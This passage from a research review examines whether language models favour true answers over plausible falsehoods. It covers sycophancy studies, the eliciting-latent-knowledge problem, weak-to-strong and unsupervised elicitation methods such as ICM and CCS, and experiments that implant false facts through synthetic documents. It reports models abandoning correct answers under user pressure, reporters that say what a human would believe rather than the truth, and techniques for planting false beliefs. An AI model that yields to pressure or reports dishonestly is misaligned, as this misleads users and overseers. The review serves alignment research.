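Wen and colleagues suggest that the cause is limited capacity. On their account, a network learns shallow patterns early, such as continuing a sequence, and the circuits for these patterns later compete for capacity with circuits that generalise better. The text in each stretch of pre-training then determines which circuits dominate. This is a conjecture, because they measured the models' answers and did not identify the competing circuits.

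Larger models followed the better rule more often when the prompt contained a tempting pattern. On one letter-counting test, the smaller OLMo 3 stayed near 0% throughout pre-training. The larger one did better on tests of this kind but could suddenly fail, and on harder tasks large models still switched between the rule and the pattern. At equal amounts of computation, larger models had no advantage, so extra parameters may help only when developers also use the additional computation needed to train them.

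*Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) indirectly supports the capacity account. Small networks were more constrained by what they had learned first, while in larger ones the units used for earlier and later material overlapped less. However, the experiments did not involve true and false claims.

Another possible explanation is that checkpoints generalise well when they have found a simple solution, as one might expect from the compression hypothesis. Wen and colleagues estimated the complexity of each checkpoint's solution from its activations and gradients, using the layer that best predicted performance. The average correlations with performance were between 0.35 and 0.56, but choosing the best layer gave about 0.4 even for random numbers. Checkpoints that generalised well could have either simple or complex activations. The analysis covered the tests with flipped labels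 and number patterns but not the true and false claims, so it is only weak evidence against the idea that models favour true answers because they are simpler.

### Separate tests, separate switches

Wen and colleagues found that correlations between checkpoints' scores on different datasets were usually low, even within the same kind of test. This is evidence against a single internal setting that determines whether a model favors truth or plausibility, because with such a setting, a checkpoint that did well on one test should do well on the others.

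The most detailed tests used reversed labels, where the examples in the prompt call positive reviews negative and negative reviews positive. A model can follow the examples or keep to the usual meaning of the words. Across checkpoints, performance on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, had a correlation of only 0.43, and the correlation between sentiment and topic classification was near zero. Performance on reworded versions of the same dataset was strongly correlated.

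The researchers think this is because the misleading cues differ. IMDB reviews are much longer and contain more words such as "happy" and "sad", which makes it harder for a model to follow the reversed labels. That explanation is plausible and fits the results for reworded datasets. Correlations were also higher in larger models, so models may behave more uniformly as they grow.

Misconceptions also differ in why people believe them. People may misjudge frogs because of how frogs look, and the length of Mercury's day because of how days work on Earth. A checkpoint that resists one kind might still accept the other, although the study did not break down its true and false claims by subject. An overall score on misconceptions is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will answer questions about nutrition or law.

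### Choosing checkpoints and data

If checkpoints differ this much, a developer could save many of them and build on the best one. Wen and colleagues tried this with two checkpoints of the larger OLMo 3, one saved at 4.5 trillion tokens that did well across their tests and one saved at 4.9 trillion that did badly. After the same fine-tuning on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint correctly answered 36.3% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, compared with 29.8% for the later one. After general fine-tuning, the earlier checkpoint was also more robust when an attacker wrote the opening of a harmful reply for it to continue (53% against 21%). It also generalised better than the final pre-trained model.

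The choice of checkpoint therefore affected later training. Fine-tuning on insecure code likewise made some checkpoints more broadly misaligned and others slightly safer. But neither of the main outcomes measured resistance to misconceptions, so a developer who wanted that would have to test for it directly, especially since the correlations between tests were low.

The researchers also tried to prevent the switching by choosing the training text. They continued pre-training from an intermediate checkpoint on either random text, text that had made the model better at the sums in the original run, or text that had made it more inclined to continue the sequence. The model kept switching when trained on random text, but with each of the other selections it followed the intended rule fairly consistently. This is the best evidence that the training text influences which rule a model follows, although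 it comes from one small experiment on one arithmetic test.

Nobody appears to have used the method to make a model prefer surprising truths to plausible falsehoods. Doing so would require test claims whose truth is already known, so that developers could see which text helped. They could assemble such claims for astronomy or zoology, but not for a subject where experts might share the misconception.

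### When the user supplies the wrong answer

A false answer can also become more plausible because someone in the conversation endorses it. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give way to a user's view without new evidence. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured how often this makes models abandon correct answers. They tested 56 open models with between 0.3 and 32 billion parameters, and gave each one a question with a correct answer a and a plausible false answer b. The model's preference for the truth is the margin

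$$S=\log P(a)-\log P(b)$$

They kept only items with a positive margin under a neutral prompt that the model had answered correctly at least once in 20 free-form attempts. Then they added a sentence that endorsed the false answer. The model switches to the false answer if this sentence lowers the margin by more than its starting value. For example, if a model gives the true answer a probability of 80% and the false one 20%, its margin is log 4. An endorsement that makes the false answer five times as likely relative to the true one would therefore change its choice.

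| What the prompt added | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| an expert endorses the false answer | 55% |
| a random person endorses it | 46% |
| most people endorse it | 21% |
| the user believes it, from very unsure to very sure | 17%, 24%, 34%, 47% |
| a reward for giving it | 33% |
| the user's identity, or a reward with no answer attached | below 1% |

These rates combine base and post-trained models. De Marez and colleagues compared the two using pairs of models of the same family and size, and only items on which both models had favoured the correct answer beforehand. The base models stopped favouring the correct answer on 23.3% of these items, and the post-trained models on 16.3%. The comparison rests on only 87 distinct questions, but it shows that a base model can favour the correct answer under neutral questioning and stop favouring it when one sentence of the prompt supports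 a false answer.

Larger base models had larger margins, but pressure also moved them slightly more, so it changed their answers at nearly the same rate regardless of size. Post-training helped mainly by increasing the margin. Pressure did not move the post-trained models detectably less relative to their confidence. Post-training also made some small models less robust. In 17 of 23 pairs of base and post-trained models, the post-trained model was more robust to whichever kind of pressure affected it most, and five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer.

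The test items exclude any misconception that a model already prefers to the truth. Among the remaining questions, a model should prefer the truth by the smallest margin where the false answer is tempting, so it should take the least pressure to change its answer there. A user who already believes the misconception and asks a model to confirm it may therefore get a worse answer than one would expect from a neutral test.

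Huang and Cai traced when this kind of yielding appears. They tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models, 504 of them from pre-training. Most of their tests used short moral stories, but they also gave some models 240 factual claims based on TruthfulQA, half of them true. They wrote the assistant's first answer themselves, then had the user either disagree or make a neutral remark, and measured the second answer. The table shows how much more often the model dropped the first answer after disagreement than after the neutral remark, in percentage points:

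| Base model | Before post-training | Post-trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, 7B | 39 | 50 and 68 |
| OLMo 3, 32B | 35 | 29 and 33 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 6 | 12 to 25 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 20 | 9 to 16 |

All four base models gave way to the user's disagreement to some extent, but by very different amounts, and post-training made some models give way more and others less. The researchers supplied the first answer, so a model that dropped it may not have represented it as true, and may even have been correcting an error. But in most of the post-trained models, the user's opinion had about as much influence when the first answer was correct as when it was wrong, so these models were not mainly correcting errors.

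The moral stories show that ordinary web text is not always the cause of the effect. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the effect rose from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 steps when the developers added data that contained instructions. They did this late in training, before releasing the model as a base model. An 8-billion-parameter Apertus model showed little of the effect until fine-tuning, while K2-Horizon, another open model, already showed it at its first published checkpoint. To measure what predicting web text contributes, a developer would have to test checkpoints from before any instruction data was added.

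The framing of a question can affect a model's answers from very early in pre-training. Huang and Cai describe an anonymous manuscript, *Learning to be fooled* (2026), which found that a suggested answer began to sway OLMo 2 within the first few billion tokens. Leading questions also had persistent effects on particular items, even after accounting for the model's answers to neutral versions. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) found a similar pattern in what models write about their own consciousness. The rate at which OLMo denied being conscious differed between five framings by 0.4 percentage points before training, and by at least 31.6 points from the first billion tokens onwards.

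Base models may be more stable when a user challenges them without naming another answer. According to Huang and Cai, a second anonymous manuscript found that base models seldom gave up correct answers under a bare challenge such as "Are you sure?", and that the tendency to do so appeared after post-training. The difference makes sense for a text predictor, because a stated opinion makes one particular answer more likely in the text that follows, whereas a bare challenge gives little indication of the next answer.

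## Whether weak or missing labels are enough to bring out true answers

Developers who cannot get reliable labels can train on labels that are sometimes wrong, train only on questions easy enough for people to label correctly, or use no human labels at all. All three methods rely on the model having learned the difference between true and false in pre-training, so that later training only has to bring out that knowledge.

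### Reporting what the model knows, or what the labeller would say

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, use the example of an AI system that guards a diamond to illustrate the problem. Part of the system, the predictor, takes a camera recording and a plan of action and predicts what the camera will show next. Suppose a robber blocks the camera with a screen that shows the diamond in its place. To predict the picture correctly, the predictor has to represent the screen in some way, but a person who sees only the picture will think the diamond is safe. The developers therefore train a reporter, an extra component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They can label the answers only in situations that people fully understand.

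Two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator puts what the predictor represents into human terms, while a human simulator gives the answer a person would reach from watching the video. As with the nurse's labels, correct labels fit both equally well, and any mistake by the labeller favours the human simulator.

### Which is easier to learn?

When the labels are all correct, inductive bias determines which reporter training produces. It plausibly favours the direct translator, because the simulator has to contain a model of how a person understands the world, while the translator needs only a kind of dictionary that links each human concept to the predictor's variables. A penalty on complexity might then be enough to select the translator.

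Christiano and colleagues reply that the simulator's size depends only on the human model, while the dictionary grows with the gap between the predictor's and the human's ways of representing the world. For example, if the predictor worked with atoms or fields, a rule for counting the people in a room could be extremely long.

The argument seems even weaker for a language model. Pre-training has already taught the network to predict what many kinds of people write, so fine-tuning would not have to build a human simulator from scratch. But probes show that the network also distinguishes internally between true and false statements to some extent. True answers and answers that imitate people may both be easy to learn, and it is hard to say in general which are easier.

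A preference for speed might also favour the translator, because it can look up what the predictor has already worked out, while the simulator has to reason from the video. However, if the training questions are easy, imitating a person's reasoning about them may take little computation, and finding the answer in an enormous predictor may take more. Christiano and colleagues consider this objection less damaging than the others, because harder training questions might give the translator the advantage.

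Another proposal penalises a reporter for using the later stages of the predictor's computation. The predictor must compute what happens to the diamond before it can compute what the camera shows, so the translator should be able to answer from earlier stages. But a careful robber might disable the camera first and decide later whether to steal the diamond. The predictor could then compute that nobody will notice a theft before it computes whether there is one.

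The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, ran a contest for better ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* gives counterexamples to the main types of proposal. One proposal is to penalize abrupt changes in answers, which might expose the simulator. In a series of robberies where the screen goes up faster each time, until it goes up between two camera frames, the translator's answers would barely change from one robbery to the next, but the simulator would suddenly switch from "stolen" to "safe". The counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Inserting "not" makes a small change to its internal state but a large change to the world it describes, so the translator's answers would change abruptly too.

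The researchers present these counterexamples as situations that could occur, without estimating how likely they are. They want a method that works however training shapes the model, so they reject any proposal with a plausible exception. They also consider it plausible on its face that training on easy questions would produce honest answers to hard ones. Their arguments therefore show that nobody has a general reason to rule out that training produces a simulator, but they don't show that it usually does.

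### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Experimenters can study fallible labels by using a weak model in place of the person. UK AISI credits Burns and co-authors (2023) with identifying this problem, known as weak-to-strong supervision. A small model labels a set of questions, with some mistakes, and the experimenters fine-tune a larger pre-trained model on those labels. They know the true answers, so they can also fine-tune a copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could have done. The usual measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

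$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{A_{\text{weak-to-strong}}-A_{\text{weak}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}}-A_{\text{weak}}}$$

A_weak is the small model's accuracy, A_weak-to-strong is the larger model's accuracy after training on the small model's labels, and A_ceiling is the larger model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If these are 60%, 75% and 90%, the larger model has recovered half the gap between A_weak and A_ceiling. If it perfectly imitated the small model, it would recover none of the gap.

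If a teacher's errors are random, a larger model trained on its labels can beat it just by learning the regular part of those labels, so a positive score does not prove that the larger model reports what it knows. Coherent errors are a harder test. Human misconceptions may be easier for a large model to predict than a small network's errors, because so many of those misconceptions appear in its training text.

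How well the approach works also seems to depend on the task. According to UK AISI, Burns and co-authors showed that consistency-based methods often fail to give a useful signal for training reward models. This is discouraging for subjects without an answer key, where developers rely on reward models to score open-ended answers.

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) showed five annotators pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which the man had written. The annotators chose correctly for about 60% of the test pairs, while a base model prompted with correctly labelled examples reached about 80%. The model did much worse when its examples had the annotators' labels, but only 53.8% of those labels were correct, which is close to guessing. The result shows that poor labels can hide a model's ability, but it does not show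 that the model had learned to imitate the annotators.

### Learning from easy questions

Even if developers leave out every question that people might get wrong, a human simulator (a model that gives the answers people would give) still fits the remaining labels. Whether the trained model answers hard questions truthfully therefore depends on how it generalises.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained probes on base models using simple labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. They then used the probes to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, a good result for a subject so different from the training examples. On the 8-billion-parameter version it reached only 0.67, but another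 method got 0.75 from the same model, so the smaller model contained information that the easy examples did not bring out.

This agrees with the earlier finding that probes trained on single sums did badly on longer ones. Easy labels can transfer surprisingly far, but success on one hard subject does not guarantee success on another.

### Labels that a model can predict from one another

Wen and colleagues used no human labels. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), starts with unlabelled claims and searches for true/false labels that a base model can easily predict from one another. They then fine-tune the model on the labelled claims or put them in its prompt as examples.

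The main part of the score is mutual predictability:

$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D)=\sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\;D\setminus\{(x_i,y_i)\}\big)$$

D is the whole labelled set, x_i is a claim and y_i is its label. For each claim, the method puts all the other claims and their labels in the prompt and measures the probability the model gives the chosen label. Labels that mark every correct sum true and every incorrect one false should score well, because the model can recognise the pattern and apply it to the remaining claim, while random labels should score badly.

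Marking every claim true would also be highly predictable. To prevent this, the method subtracts the number of logical contradictions, I(D):

$$U(D)=\alpha\,\mathcal{P}_\theta(D)-\mathcal{I}(D)$$

The contradictions are simple. Two different answers to a maths problem cannot both be true, and if response A is better than response B, then B cannot be better than A. The weight α usually starts at 50, so raising the probability of one label from 0.6 to 0.9 adds about 20 to the score, while a contradictory pair subtracts only 2. This may be why Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score still left many contradictions, so they added a step that repairs them directly.

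There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the method searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim, or one it has already labelled, and chooses the label that the model finds more likely given the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent combinations for that pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
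4. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by an amount d, it accepts the change with probability e^(−d/T).

The search's temperature, T, starts at 10 and falls toward 0.01, so the search accepts harmful changes more readily early on than later. It can also revisit old labels, which lets it recover from a bad start. When Wen and colleagues began with eight wrong labels on TruthfulQA, final accuracy fell only moderately.

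They tested the method on Llama 3.1 base models, with 8 billion parameters for the maths task and 70 billion for the others. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting models in per cent:

| Task | Human or reference labels | ICM labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 |
| Is this answer to a TruthfulQA question true? | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 |
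| Which of two chat responses is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5 | 79.7 | 77.0 |

The labels in the first column are correct, except in the chat task, where each training example had a single human annotation. On that task, the model trained without human labels did better than the one trained with them. On the first three tasks, the base models often did no better than guessing when given no examples.

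The researchers also tried the method at commercial scale. They trained a reward model on labels from the pre-trained version of Claude 4 Sonnet, then used it to train an assistant. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. But another reward model graded the answers, so this experiment measures how highly that model scored them more than whether they were true.

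ICM did no better than guessing when Wen and colleagues tested it on pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. Pre-training gives a model no reason to connect good poetry with the sun, so no search over the model's own predictions could find the rule. ICM can bring out only concepts that are already salient to the model, meaning that they stand out as a natural way to divide up the examples. According to a summary on the forum LessWrong, also called *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, ICM also cannot handle long inputs, because it has to fit many examples into one prompt.

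### How much comes from pre-training

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested how much of the search for coherent labels is needed to bring out true answers. They tried much simpler methods on the same datasets and measured how far each one closed the gap between a base model given no examples and the same model prompted with many correctly labelled ones.

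Putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt closed between 53% and 93% of the gap. Random labels carry no information about which claims are true, so this improvement must come from what the model learned in pre-training. The examples presumably showed the model the kind of task and the answer format. On TruthfulQA, four randomly labelled examples raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points.

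Simple bootstrapping, which uses the model's predictions from one round as the example labels in the next, closed 83% to 100% of the gap when the researchers also removed logical contradictions. It did this without the full search or any direct measurement of mutual predictability. This makes it more likely that the base model could already do these tasks and that the results don't depend on ICM's particular score.

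An experiment by Wen and colleagues also supports this. ICM's labels worked better as examples in a prompt than correct labels with the same number of errors added at random. In the earlier experiment on addition, however, a model's own mistakes did more harm than random ones. The difference may be that the addition models had to learn a skill from their training answers, while these labels only had to indicate a concept the model already had. Labels that match the model's own understanding, errors included, may indicate that concept more clearly.

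Training on correct labels outperforms simple unsupervised methods when there are more training examples. The original experiments used about 2,000. With about 30,000, correct labels improved the fine-tuned models by roughly another 10 percentage points, while the simple unsupervised methods mostly did not improve, and some fell to nearly the level of guessing. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at that size. They suggest that larger training runs teach the model something new, which a method that draws only on existing abilities cannot do.

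Another problem with the TruthfulQA result is that, according to Shrivastava and colleagues, the consistency check used the true labels, requiring all answers with the same true label to receive the same predicted label. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government, and its false answers include London, Rome and Moscow. The check forces the method to label all of these alike, so labelling one correctly makes the others correct too. Because the answers contradict one another, the method is also more likely to label the whole group false. This could have raised the 90.9% in the table, though nobody has measured by how much. Wen and colleagues found that removing the consistency check reduced performance on TruthfulQA only moderately, which limits how much of the result this problem can explain. They also acknowledge that the test data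 might have appeared in Llama's pre-training text.

Reproducing ICM has been difficult. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the released code on the chat-response task, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the method had labelled 256 examples. On the blog posts, it peaked at about 65% and fell to 60%. They had confirmed their settings with the original team, and other researchers told them of similar problems. But the original team had repeated its experiments several times, and one member had replicated the findings on another base model with separate code. Given this disagreement, the simpler methods are better evidence than ICM's scores about what base models know.

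The successes support the claim that a suitable prompt can make a base model separate true answers from false ones quite well without correct labels, on school maths and common misconceptions. They do not show that the model would give those true answers under ordinary questioning, or that it would separate truth from falsehood in a dataset where some other distinction stood out more.

### Do true answers hang together better?

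Methods like ICM assume that the most coherent set of labels is the true one. The assumption has some merit, because anyone who defends a false claim against enough questions will have to add more false claims to support it. The errors Krestnikov studied also seemed to do worse when they conflicted with other areas of mathematics.

But the argument helps only if the labelled set includes questions whose answers would conflict with a falsehood. Suppose every frog in a set of claims about animals is labelled a reptile. The labels are consistent unless the set also includes claims about, for example, how reptiles and amphibians develop. ICM's logical checks would miss even that conflict, because they compare only different answers to the same question, or the two orders of a comparison.

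Logical checks also often cannot distinguish a set of labels from its exact opposite. Wen and colleagues give the example of four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, and the same two comparisons for cheating on software tests and writing correct code. Labeling honesty and correct code as more harmless is consistent, but so is labeling lying and cheating as more harmless. ICM chooses the first set of labels because the base model gives them a higher probability, based on what it has learned about the word "harmless".

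*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that ICM, bootstrapping and debate between models all optimise, exactly or approximately, the joint likelihood of a model's answers under the pre-trained model, which acts as the prior. Its main theorem is that this works when the prior is a good approximation to the process that generates the data. For questions of fact, the pre-trained model would therefore already have to assign a higher likelihood to the true set of answers than to the alternatives. If it assigned a higher likelihood to a shared misconception, making its answers more coherent could spread the misconception.

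Researchers don't yet know how often truth has the advantage. UK AISI describes a hypothesis that truthful explanations form smaller and more self-consistent groups than deceptive ones. This would justify adding rules to debates between models, because the rules should then eliminate false arguments faster than true ones. UK AISI says the hypothesis still needs to be stated formally and tested experimentally, and that nobody knows whether consistency over a fixed number of questions ensures consistency over all of them. Christiano and colleagues doubt that consistency checks always expose a dishonest reporter, because the checks would then be enough to determine the truth on their own. They suspect that several consistent stories usually remain, although they call their argument far from watertight.

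### When another consistent feature wins

The best-known demonstration of the problem concerns contrast-consistent search (CCS), an earlier unsupervised method by Burns and co-authors. CCS turns each yes/no question into two texts, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No", and trains a probe p on the model's activations for both. For each question it minimises

$$\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

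The first term makes the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term discourages the probe from giving both a probability near one half.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero CCS loss without tracking truth. It can instead track any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. If the probe gives x⁺ the value h and x⁻ the value 1 − h, the two values add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so the loss is zero. The solution CCS finds depends on which feature is most prominent in the activations.

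They tested this on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, using probes to sort film reviews into positive and negative. On ordinary prompts, CCS and two other unsupervised methods did well. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. The two other methods and many of the CCS probes sorted the prompts by the added word instead.

A more realistic version of the prompt said what a character named Alice thought of the review. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Another test asked for the topic of a text without giving Alice's answer, but earlier examples in the prompt showed that she always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. On texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, while the other two methods mostly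 gave the right one.

Probes trained with correct labels worked well in all these experiments, so the correct answers were present in the activations. The unsupervised methods failed because something else was easier to find. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated consistency checks to have the same weakness. They think a model probably also represents the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people, and each set can be about as consistent as the truth.

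They caution that in the version of the Alice experiments with a stated opinion, the probe might only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt, not any representation of what she believed. So the experiments clearly show that a probe can detect a consistent feature instead of truth, but only suggest that a simulated person's beliefs would be such a feature.

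Wen and colleagues developed ICM partly in response to this criticism. They argue that mutual predictability supplies what simple consistency lacks, and ICM did much better on TruthfulQA than CCS, which reached only 63%. But TruthfulQA has no competing feature like Alice's opinion, so Canavan and colleagues built datasets that do. They tested CCS, bootstrapped prompting, easy-to-hard probes and several combinations on Llama 3.1 base models.

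One experiment used school maths problems with two candidate solutions each, and made one solution, chosen at random, stand out. When a character in the prompt agreed with that solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The character's opinion was the most distracting of the three features, which fits the earlier results on sycophancy.

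A more worrying failure occurred with political statements. Each was labeled for accuracy and for political leaning, and the two labels were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked about accuracy, nearly every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method still sorted the statements more by political leaning than by accuracy. The exceptions were ensembles of many probes. Training on easy true and false statements was meant to make the probe separate statements by truth, but it did not prevent this failure.

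Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths solutions with political value judgements that have no factual answer. A good method would give confident scores to the maths and uncertain scores to the value judgements. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but all of them gave about equally confident scores to the political claims, so the scores alone could not show which answers rested on knowledge.

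They did not test ICM, which takes a lot of compute, or any method that fine-tunes the whole model, so one of these might do better. Some of their datasets are also artificial. But bootstrapped prompting produces labels about as accurate as ICM's on standard tests, and it also struggled with competing features. In a subject without an answer key, developers would have no test labels to check whether a method had sorted claims by political leaning or popular opinion instead of truth, and its labels could look coherent even if it had.

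## What happens when a model is trained on false answers

If pre-training biases a model toward truth, later training on falsehoods should reveal the bias. False claims should take more training to learn than true ones and, once learned, should have less effect on the model's answers to related questions. The model should also be able to correct false claims by reasoning about them, since they conflict with much of what it learned before. These predictions compare falsehoods with truths, but several of the relevant experiments trained models only on falsehoods. Those experiments can show that a model resisted a claim, but not that it did so because the claim was false.

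### How much text it takes to implant a falsehood

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a post-trained chat model. For each fact, they started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. A language model then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, academic papers and textbooks. They fine-tuned Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages, using the pre-training objective. This method, called synthetic document fine-tuning, roughly imitates pre-training on a corpus in which a falsehood appears many times.

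They chose four kinds of falsehood:

| Kind | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| events after the training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | nothing the model has read |
| earlier events | the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | some of the training text |
| subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | technical knowledge, on inspection |
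| egregious errors | gravity follows an inverse cube law | basic science |

The model usually began to affirm a falsehood after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. Egregious falsehoods required more text, and more varied text. When the researchers kept the amount of training fixed but used 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000, the model affirmed one egregious falsehood 50% of the time, down from 80%. The rate for plausible falsehoods hardly fell.

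The probability the model assigned to a false answer before training predicted how well that answer could be implanted, with r² values near 0.6 on most measures. Less probable falsehoods were harder to implant, but equally improbable truths might have been just as hard. Testing for a bias toward truth would require pairing each falsehood with an equally improbable truth and comparing how much training text each one needs.

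The effect of document quality fits Krestnikov's results on coherent errors. Slocum and colleagues started with a poor set of documents, and the model learned much better once they removed contradictions with the invented world and stated the false claim more directly. Making the documents more realistic helped much less. The model learned a falsehood equally well from documents that cited famous institutions, invented ones or none, although replacing technical language with everyday language weakened some results. A well-known name on a document is a less reliable guide than the reliability tags in the earlier experiment, which always predicted whether a definition was right.

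Training loss gives another measure of how hard a falsehood is to learn. In *Shape of Thought*, a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters had a starting loss of 0.86 on human-written correct solutions to maths problems. On solutions written by a larger Gemma model, its starting loss was 0.57 when the final answers were right and 0.59 when the reasoning was flawed throughout. The smaller model therefore predicted flawed solutions in a familiar style better than correct solutions written by people. However, these losses are averages over every token, so they could hide a much higher loss on the few tokens where a solution goes wrong.

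### Text that says a claim is false

A corpus often mentions a falsehood in order to reject it. One would expect a model to learn from such text that the claim is false, but fine-tuning can have the opposite effect, which researchers call negation neglect. They demonstrated it with six invented claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python. They generated documents that treated each claim as true, then added several sentences before and after the text warning that it was fabricated. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, on each claim, and measured how often its answers to 50 questions affirmed it:

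| What the model received | Answers that affirmed the claim |
|---|---|
| nothing | 2.5% |
| fine-tuning on documents that assert the claim | 92.4% |
| fine-tuning on the same documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| fine-tuning on documents that also give the true version of events | 39.9% |
| the documents with warnings, in the prompt only | 15.3% |

The last row shows that the model could understand the warnings when it read them, but it largely failed to retain them when it was trained on the documents. Repeating the warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim did not help. When the documents instead called a claim fictional, or gave it a 3% chance of being true, a smaller Qwen3.5 model still affirmed it more than 97% of the time. But when the denial was part of the sentence itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", the models mostly learned it correctly, affirming the two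 false claims tested this way 0% and 7% of the time.

A further experiment suggests why. The researchers fine-tuned the smaller model on documents that repeatedly denied that Vesuvius erupted in 2015. At the same time, they trained it on answers to 150 questions, and these answers kept it from affirming the eruption. This model learned to predict the documents as well as one trained without the extra answers; both had a loss of 1.12. A model can therefore fit the documents and still treat the claim as false. But when the researchers dropped the extra answers and continued training on the documents, the model soon began to affirm the eruption.

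The model therefore has an inductive bias toward whatever the body of the text asserts, which here is false. This bias was strongest for the more plausible claims.

It is uncertain how far negation neglect applies to pre-training. Models do not treat Harry Potter as a real person, as they presumably would if it applied fully. A pre-training corpus also contains many documents that describe him as a character in a book. The researchers mention an informal, unpublished run that mixed equal numbers of documents asserting a claim and documents denying it within the sentence. Belief in the most absurd claims stayed near zero. Pre-training may therefore avoid most negation neglect because other text supplies the truth. Other text would not correct a hoax that appears mainly in articles that retell it at length under a warning.

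The result is also evidence against the idea that models learn in pre-training to discount unreliable text. A model that had learned this well should have discounted documents labeled as fabricated.

### Whether a false belief spreads

A model could repeat a false statement without using it anywhere else, so Slocum and colleagues tested whether an implanted fact affects tasks that don't mention it, which they call generality. They trained a model to affirm that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, then asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one.

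Except for the egregiously false ones, the implanted facts shaped most answers to practical tasks and also affected answers to the indirect questions. The false law of gravity even changed one model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The facts spread this far mainly because the training documents were varied. Training on paraphrases of a single description worked about as well on direct questions but much worse on the practical tasks and indirect questions. Some of the spread may be less impressive than it looks, because the descriptions on which the documents were based spelled out some of the false facts' implications.

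Smaller models gave less consistent results. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used truth probes to track 20 related statements for each of three egregiously false claims. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, training on documents in which the result of a sum depends on where it is calculated raised the probe's estimate of the probability that this claim was true by 0.54, and raised its estimate for related statements by 0.16. Training on false baking instructions raised the estimate for those instructions by 0.38 but did not raise it for related statements.

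In the same model, plain truths and plain falsehoods on other subjects became harder to tell apart, with the gap between their average probabilities falling from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. The post attributes this to the false content, since training on travel-booking dialogues left the gap unchanged. But training on ordinary maths problems reduced it to 0.75, so a change of subject could explain much of the drop.

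### False answers about who wrote a blog

A model trained to give false answers might become less honest in general, especially if it has the information to answer correctly. This is different from the false answers spreading to other facts. Two researchers tested this in 2026 with Qwen 2.5 32B. They gave it 400 blog posts and asked it to infer each author's gender from the writing, cite evidence and choose an answer. It chose the wrong gender 29% of the time, and sometimes its reasoning favoured one gender while its final answer named the other.

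With the best prompting, the model can identify the author's gender about 80% of the time when it compares two posts. The researchers therefore think a model's answers on this task may not reflect what it has learned. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a pair of posts gives the model more information than a single post.

The researchers made true and false training sets in two ways. For the filtered sets, they put transcripts that ended in the right answer in the true set and those that ended in the wrong answer in the false set. These two sets contain different posts, and the wrong answers presumably come from harder ones. The overwritten sets avoid this problem because both use the same 284 transcripts with right answers. For the false version, the researchers switched the final answer and left the reasoning unchanged.

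They then tested the trained models on unrelated behaviour. Their main test had 90 questions on subjects the Chinese state censors. A judge model scored how far each answer adopted the Communist Party's framing or deflected the question. Other tests covered false premises, common misconceptions, social bias, sycophancy and lying under pressure.

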